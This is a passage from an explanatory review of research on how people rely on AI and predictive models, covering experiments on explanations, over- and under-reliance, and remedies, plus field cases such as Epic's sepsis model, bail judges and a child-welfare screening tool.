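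| Röber's intervals | No clear difference | Not tested separately | Chose the AI more often |

Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether explanations improve their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then saw an explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, but they were no more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people follow the AI somewhat more without substantially changing their accuracy, however persuasive the text was. A company that only asked users how they felt about either system could mistake higher confidence for better decisions.

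### Choosing not to see an explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) let participants choose whether to see an explanation, whereas in all the experiments above the researchers decided. Participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real loans of $10,000 from a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of which borrowers would fail to repay. When explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers for being women or not being white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable.

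When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, however, they sought out the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, which let participants follow a profitable recommendation without learning that it might be discriminatory. This avoidance faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, which suggests that participants were not just trying to save effort.

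Rand's (2026) account of this research is titled *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, but the participants were only playing the part of loan officers. Real loan officers might worry more about breaking the law, or face more pressure to make money. Still, the experiment adds a different kind of drawback to Vasconcelos's account. Even an explanation that is quick to read can be unwelcome, because someone who learns that a recommendation is discriminatory may have to choose between acting fairly and earning a bonus.

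Chan's participants also undervalued explanations for a less self-interested reason. In another experiment, they could make more accurate decisions by combining an explanation with their private information, but they undervalued the explanation because they failed to think through how it would help them in each possible situation.

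## Experiments on following wrong predictions, and on ways to prevent it

Researchers have tried many ways besides explanations to change how much people rely on a predictive model. Most aim to stop people following wrong predictions. But people also reject predictions that would have helped them, and a remedy for one mistake can make the other worse.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

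Two well-known findings seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion. Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, then chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen its mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even though it was more accurate than they were. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation. Participants estimated something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw advice and could revise their estimate. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

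Two differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict. Dietvorst's participants turned away from a model after seeing it fail, while Logg's did not learn whether the advice was right. Using the model also often required Dietvorst's participants to give up their own judgement, but Logg's were comparing an algorithm with other people. When Logg's team asked people to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

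Later studies support the first explanation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites experiments in which people who saw an AI fail early followed its advice less afterwards. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, and relied more on an AI after it had repeatedly given them correct advice.

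Srinivasan and Thomason followed this process over 30 problems in *Adjust for Trust* (2026). After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in an AI assistant from 0 to 10. The researchers then looked at what participants did the next time they disagreed with the assistant. When doctors' trust was high, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures pool participants, so they mix changes in one person's trust with lasting differences between people. But they show that users of a single system can be both too trusting and too sceptical.

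### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If people average 70 points alone with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.64 means they average about 76 with AI.

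The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for experiments on generative AI and extract the results. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, though only 171 of these included the AI working alone.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
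|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, yet both find that AI helps people on average and that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The intervals in the second row overlap, so the figures do not show that the shortfall has grown. The AI agents may also have missed papers or copied numbers wrongly, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage.

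In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro's team illustrates this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When they had to classify photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 wrong predictions. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

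In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. As an AI improves, this arrangement becomes harder to justify by accuracy alone, because the person has fewer errors to catch and more correct predictions to overrule. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports a similar pattern in health care. It summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians generally did better with AI, but a clinician and an AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

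### Radiologists who gave good predictions too little weight

Following wrong predictions only partly explains this shortfall. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess patients' chest X-rays by estimating the probability of various abnormalities and saying whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI's estimated probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but did not use clinical histories. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

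The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Ideally combining its predictions with the radiologists' own would have raised the AUC to 0.88. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their own towards them, shrinking the average gap by about 18%, but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses. The AI helped when it was confident that a patient did not have a condition, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent. This should not happen if radiologists weigh evidence correctly, because they would then give an uninformative prediction hardly any weight.

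Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by two errors. In a simplified version of their model, a radiologist updates the odds that a patient has a condition like this:

odds after seeing the AI = odds before × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is for a patient with the condition than for one without it, given what the radiologist already knows. A radiologist who weighs this evidence correctly has a *b* of 1. The first error is giving the AI too little weight, which puts *b* below 1. The second is treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own prediction, although both come from the same X-ray.

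Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and gives the patient a 20% chance of having the condition, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI responds to the same shadow. Its prediction alone is three times as likely for a patient with the condition as for one without it, but a radiologist who has already taken the shadow into account should multiply the odds by only 1.2, which gives 23%. A radiologist who mistakes the prediction for new evidence but gives it a *b* of 0.5 multiplies the odds by √3, or about 1.7, which gives 30%, so they move too far even though they underweight the AI. If they treat every patient whose risk is above 25%, the AI's prediction leads them to treat a patient they should have left untreated.

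The researchers prove that underweighting alone could not cause this, because the radiologist would move in the right direction and stop too soon. The harm comes from radiologists counting the same evidence twice. Given how these radiologists behaved, the best system would send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. It would send many more cases to radiologists with AI assistance if they combined the two sources of evidence correctly.

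### Physicians and planted errors

Physicians have also made too little use of language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it.

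In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice from a language model would mislead physicians. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six ChatGPT-4o recommendations. The physicians could consult the recommendations as well as ordinary references, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group did so.

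Physicians given recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 23 to 28 points.

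Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would lower physicians' scores, so the result does not demonstrate automation bias. The trial did not test this, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. Researchers would need another group that received the same errors in the same words but believed they came from a colleague. If that group did as badly as the one given ChatGPT's errors, the problem would be misleading advice in general, rather than how physicians treat advice from a machine. A group with no advice would show whether flawed advice made physicians do worse than they would have on their own or only deprived them of good advice.

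Kokje and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment on another task, face matching, that gives the objection some support. People trusted an AI's judgement more than another person's but performed about equally well with either. Still, the objection is about the cause of the effect, not its size. A hospital that gives its doctors a fallible system needs to know how many of the system's errors they will miss, whether or not they would miss the same errors from a colleague.

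Experience seems to offer a little protection against following wrong predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The ten right suggestions at the start may help explain why these radiologists followed the system much more readily than those in Agarwal's study.

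### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Their experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

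In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification for every answer.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| With access to an assistant that was right | 71.0% |
| With access to an assistant that was wrong | 31.5% |

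Access to right answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and access to wrong ones lowered it by 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). These figures include nearly half of the puzzles, on which people did not consult the assistant. When they consulted it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People with access were also more confident in their answers overall, at 77% compared with 65% for those working alone.

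The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach by themselves, and some participants had probably thought of them before asking. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of that influence, because the researchers randomly chose who had access and which answers were wrong.

In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered their accuracy but did not reliably change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

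### What an assistant that is often wrong can show

The assistants in Shaw and Nave's experiments and in Qazi's trial were wrong about half the time, far more often than a useful system would be. Researchers set the error rate this high because, if only one recommendation in 20 were wrong, about three-quarters of physicians given six cases each would never see an error.

Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn how unreliable the assistant was and presumably relied on what they already believed about chatbots. Their behaviour may therefore be a reasonable guide to how people respond when a normally reliable assistant makes a tempting mistake. Students in Skitka's flying task over-relied on a computer aid that was usually right, which also suggests that people follow wrong advice even from reliable assistants.

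These experiments are a much poorer guide to whether an assistant does more harm than good. If people kept behaving as they did in the table, and the assistant were right a share *a* of the time, they would solve this share of the puzzles:

0.710*a* + 0.315(1 − *a*).

They solved 46% alone, and would solve 51% with an assistant that is right half the time and 69% with one that is right 95% of the time. Access to the assistant would lower their accuracy only if it were right less than about 36% of the time.

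But people would probably not behave in exactly the same way. Kokje and colleagues cite evidence that people adjust how much they rely on a system to match its accuracy, even when they aren't told how accurate it is. Users of a very reliable assistant may therefore check it less and catch a smaller share of its errors, though it would make fewer of them.

The error rate matters even more when researchers test remedies. Suppose a remedy lowers over-reliance by *x* percentage points but raises under-reliance by *y*. On yes-or-no questions, it improves accuracy only if

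(1 − *a*)*x* > *ay*.

When a system is right half the time, a rise of one percentage point in under-reliance cancels out a one-point fall in over-reliance. When the system is right 95% of the time, the same rise cancels out a 19-point fall. A remedy that only makes people more sceptical can therefore improve decisions in an experiment where the system is often wrong, but worsen them in practice if the system is usually right.

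### Deciding before seeing the advice

One common proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This should make them think about the problem and give them something to compare the prediction with. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments that seemed to support this. In a 2021 experiment, people who decided first over-relied on the AI less than people who saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away. In a 2022 experiment, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with an AI less often, although less agreement can also mean rejecting more correct advice.

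Spillner's team found the opposite, that people were more likely to follow a wrong prediction if they made their own decision before seeing it. The 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted which of 15 students would drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the students. Half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the others decided first and could then change their minds. Deciding first increased the odds of following a wrong prediction by about 58%, which would raise a 50% chance to 61%. It may also have raised overall agreement with the AI, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

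The researchers suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. The studies may also disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. The 2021 experiment compared deciding first with seeing an explanation immediately, and explanations can themselves increase over-reliance. Spillner's participants had no money at stake and received no feedback. They all saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may depend partly on those four students. Those who decided first were right 67% of the time before seeing the AI's prediction, and participants overall finished at 73%, the same as the AI.

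### Advice on request, partial explanations and advice after disagreement

Kokje and colleagues tested other ways of holding advice back, using an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants decided whether two photographs of faces showed the same person. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and could see it only by asking for the other half. They asked only 26.5% of the time, and tended to follow the verdict when they did. When the verdict was available only on request, they made more mistakes on pairs where the AI was right, because they often went without useful advice. They did slightly better on pairs where it was wrong, but this could have been chance, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

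A second experiment, with 77 people, tested a partial explanation. Participants always saw the verdict and could also see a score for how similar the AI had found the two faces. The score showed how close the verdict was, but not which features led to it. When people had to request the score, they did so for 12% of right verdicts and 20% of wrong ones, so their suspicions had some basis. After requesting it, they followed the AI less often and made more mistakes when the AI was right, but did not clearly make fewer when it was wrong. Requesting the score may not have caused this, since people probably asked for the score when they already doubted the verdict. The scores also did not improve overall accuracy.

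In the third experiment, 86 people made some decisions with the AI's verdict in view from the start. For others, they decided first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The published shares of all decisions convert into these rates:

| | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer wrong when the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final answer wrong when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |
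| Final answer right overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from their experiments that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. That is true of the cases in which the advice appeared, after a person had disagreed with the AI. People then accepted only about 16% of the AI's wrong verdicts, but they also rejected about 41% of its right ones. Over all the pairs, however, the table shows more over-reliance and less under-reliance when advice was delayed. In 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong, people had already made the same mistake, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. In another 12%, they began with the right answer and switched to the wrong one.

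The first of these groups did not over-rely on the AI, because they never saw its verdict. But their final answers were still wrong, and a border officer checking passports would care about that. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant, and the figures for cases where the AI was wrong rest on only about 258 decisions in each condition.

### Warnings about error

Warning people about a model's errors is easier than changing how they work with it. Vicente and Matute asked people to classify invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased. Participants first classified 60 samples with the help of a biased AI that repeatedly made the same kind of error, and then 25 more without it. In the first experiment, one group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third received no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but emphasising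 the errors did more to reduce how often people followed wrong suggestions. It also made them less likely to repeat the AI's error after they stopped using it.

A more general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped in the second experiment. In the third, people without AI assistance made fewer errors than people with it, including those who had read the warning, so the warning did not make this AI worth using.

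A warning that applies to every prediction can't help people tell which ones are wrong, so it may also make them reject correct ones. Vicente and Matute describe earlier research in which people trusted an AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations after learning its accuracy, whether they were told it was 80% accurate or had a 20% error rate. Accepting fewer recommendations helps only if people were accepting too many to begin with.

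### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

A warning about a particular case gives people more information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 physicians, all trained in using AI. As in Qazi's trial, they worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors, but this trial used ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

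The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This average does not separate over-reliance from under-reliance, and several different effects could have produced it:

| Change in score when advice was wrong | Change when advice was right | Average with half the advice wrong | Average with one in 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
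| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +20.0 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −3.6 |

In the first row, green lights help physicians accept good advice as much as red lights help them reject bad advice. In the last row, the ratings make physicians doubt good advice, and would lower their scores with a more reliable system. Separate results for good and bad advice would show which row is closest to what happened.

Besides prompting physicians to pay attention, the ratings also gave them three other models' assessments, and some of the improvement may have come from this extra evidence. Other models might detect planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own errors, some of which those models could also make. Vaccaro's team gives a similar warning about using a second AI model to check their automated meta-analysis.

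### Advice adapted to the user's trust

If people reject good advice when their trust is low and accept bad advice when it is high, an assistant could adapt to their level of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried this with members of the public answering science questions and with doctors making diagnoses. The assistant added reasons why its answer might be right when a user's trust fell below 5 out of 10, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust rose above 8.

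The supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13–31% at moments of low trust, depending on the task and the assistant. The opposing reasons reduced over-reliance by 10–23% at moments of high trust. In both cases, the sum of the two rates also fell, so any increase in the other mistake was smaller than the reduction. Using both kinds of reason in the same session gave the best overall results. Showing supporting reasons every time was less effective and made the doctors less accurate, so the benefit came partly from the timing.

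The researchers also tested delays alone. Making people wait ten seconds before answering reduced over-reliance when their trust was high. Showing the message "AI is thinking…" for ten seconds before the prediction appeared did not reduce under-reliance when their trust was low.

These experiments had only 20 or 30 people in each group, and the assistants were wrong about 30–35% of the time. Adding the two rates together also gives them equal weight, although under-reliance does more harm when a system is usually right. After every problem, the assistant had to ask users how much they trusted it, which is a practical obstacle. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not do so accurately enough to identify when it was very high or very low.

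### Feedback and rewards

Shaw and Nave reduced both mistakes by combining rewards with feedback. In their third experiment, 450 people solved the same kind of puzzle. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| When people consulted the assistant | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
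| Followed wrong answers (over-reliance) | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Rejected right answers (under-reliance) | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Because people received the reward and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Even with both, people did worse when the assistant was wrong than when they had no assistant. Their accuracy was 45.5% when the assistant was wrong and 64.2% on the one puzzle each participant solved without it. The reward and feedback had raised these figures from 30.7% and 42.4%, but did not narrow the gap between them.

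*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 problems, without practice or feedback. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the right answers. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in those conditions, especially when people also saw explanations. With both explanations and feedback, they outperformed the better of the person or the AI working alone by an estimated 0.30 on the Hedges' *g* scale, though this could still be chance, whereas with explanations alone they did worse than that benchmark by 0.31.

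Berger and colleagues argue that people need feedback to learn when an AI's explanations are reliable, and that the existing literature therefore underestimates what people and AI can achieve together. This is plausible, but none of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways.

Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt, and outside the laboratory it often isn't. A doctor may wait weeks to find out what happened to a patient, and the outcome may depend on the treatment. For example, when pneumonia patients with asthma survived in intensive care, their survival would have seemed to confirm the model's low risk scores.

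## What happens when predictive systems are used at work

Researchers who run an experiment usually know which predictions are wrong, because they chose the cases or planted the errors. At work, people may find out late or never. As a result, an institution can adopt a model that is worse than its managers believe, and a person can follow a wrong prediction. Either failure can happen without the other. Doctors may ignore a model that their hospital overrated, and a doctor may follow a wrong prediction from an excellent model.

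### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model was a logistic regression, which people can usually interpret, but Epic kept it proprietary.

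Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their totals give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model gave alerts for 33% of sepsis cases, a measure called sensitivity. It gave alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12.1% of those patients had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients and 5.4% of those without an alert. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one case. Doctors were already treating many of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified. Only 183 alerts, or about one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

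The model's AUC was 0.63, although Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can predict that moment well from signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, which doesn't help them. Epic's model used antibiotics as a predictor, much as an X-ray network might detect a collapsed lung from the chest tube that treats it. The Michigan team therefore discarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

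Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and attributed the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its timing. The Michigan definition is more useful to a hospital that wants an early warning. More testing on held-out patients would not have settled the disagreement, because their records would have contained the same billing codes.

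This was a failure of adoption. The study measured the model's accuracy but not how doctors responded to it, so its figures do not show whether anyone over-relied on the alerts.

### The second version

Results at other hospitals varied so widely that a good result at one was weak evidence of how well the model would do at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

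Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned the new one.

| Range across the four systems | Original | Second version |
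|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients with sepsis, when alerts catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better everywhere, but it still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. The score at which alerts caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital can't just copy another's threshold. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

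Hospitals have been slow to switch. Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The comparison also does not show that alerts help patients. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so an alert that prompted those orders could make the model's prediction look correct. They think this had little effect, because recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch and all four systems had already used alerts from the old model. Their definition also excludes anyone whose sepsis went untreated.

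### Judges who overrule risk scores

Researchers study the second failure by comparing people's decisions with a system's recommendations. Field records have advantages over experiments because the stakes are real, the system makes errors at its usual rate, and researchers can follow people for years instead of an hour.

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, so that low-risk offenders could be diverted from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just either side of the cutoff, who had almost the same score but different recommendations. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but fewer than half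 of the people it favoured were diverted. Judges also seemed to use the scores less as the years went by, which a one-session experiment could not have shown.

The reform did not change the overall imprisonment rate for these offenders, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. In the published version (2024), Stevenson and Doleac also report no detectable gain in public safety.

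Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rise would have been 15 points. A judge who decides not to imprison a 19-year-old may believe the prediction and still think prison is undeserved. Counting that decision as under-reliance would confuse rejecting the recommendation with rejecting the prediction.

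Bail decisions are easier to assess because the law gives judges a narrower aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges were supposed to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. They overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

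### The outcomes of decisions nobody took

Working out whether those overrides were wise is harder than counting them, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if the judge had released them. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, for example. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that every detained defendant would have behaved well, that every one would have offended, or something in between.

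Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases almost at random. Different judges therefore see similar defendants but release different shares of them. Suppose we look only at defendants with low risk scores, and three judges have these records:

| | Share of low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 12% |
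| Judge B | 85% | 13% |
| Judge C | 90% | 14% |

Misconduct rises by one percentage point for every five-point increase in the release rate. If that trend continues until every low-scoring defendant is released, misconduct would be 16%, which is the estimated result of letting the algorithm decide. If low-scoring defendants are 83% of all defendants, the fair comparison is with a judge who also releases 83% of defendants but decides whom to release. If 18% of the people that judge releases commit misconduct, the judge's choices are worse than the algorithm's by two percentage points.

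On average, the misconduct rate among defendants released by judges was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a judge's override rate is a poor measure of the quality of the overrides. The difference in quality seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case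 in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

These estimates depend on extending the line correctly, though other ways of extending it gave similar results. They also assume that judges pursue only the goals set by law. A bail judge who was lenient to young defendants on principle, like the judges in Virginia, would look like a poor predictor. Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern within groups defined by age, race and type of charge, so such other goals are less likely to explain the overall result.

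The judges' many overrides look more like algorithm aversion than blind obedience, but even a judge who follows a recommendation may not trust it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which fits the idea that it made leniency less risky for the judge. A low score gives judges some protection from blame if someone they release reoffends. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that this brings them more trouble than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

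*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Laboratory experiments could easily miss this kind of reliance because their participants don't face voters.

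### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what people do when a system they use every day goes wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool used public records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later enter care or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of entering care was high enough, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

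The county later discovered that the tool had been misreading some records, often as zeros. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

Screeners overrode 34% of the mandatory flags. Among flags that appeared only because of the fault, they overrode 43%. They did better still at spotting scores that were too low:

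| Calls with a displayed score of 11–15 | Investigated | Family accepted for services after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| All others | About 30% | 15% |

For scores that were too high, the pattern was much weaker, and appeared clearly only among the highest scores.

The screeners may not have noticed that anything was wrong. They could still hear the caller's account and open the original records, where the information the tool had misread was correct. Anyone who gave those records some weight would have leaned towards the correct score without knowing that the displayed one was faulty. That is reassuring, but it depends on people having a separate source of information and the time to use it. These screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well.

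They also wonder whether displaying the inputs behind each score would have helped screeners catch the fault sooner, or led them to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

This result is compatible with the findings about bail judges, because the two studies tested different things. De-Arteaga's team tested whether people departed from the tool more often when it malfunctioned. Angelova's team tested whether people's departures improved on the decisions of a tool that was working normally. Screeners could override a malfunctioning tool more often and still make worse decisions when they override a working one. People can also look up a misread record, but not whether a defendant will return to court.

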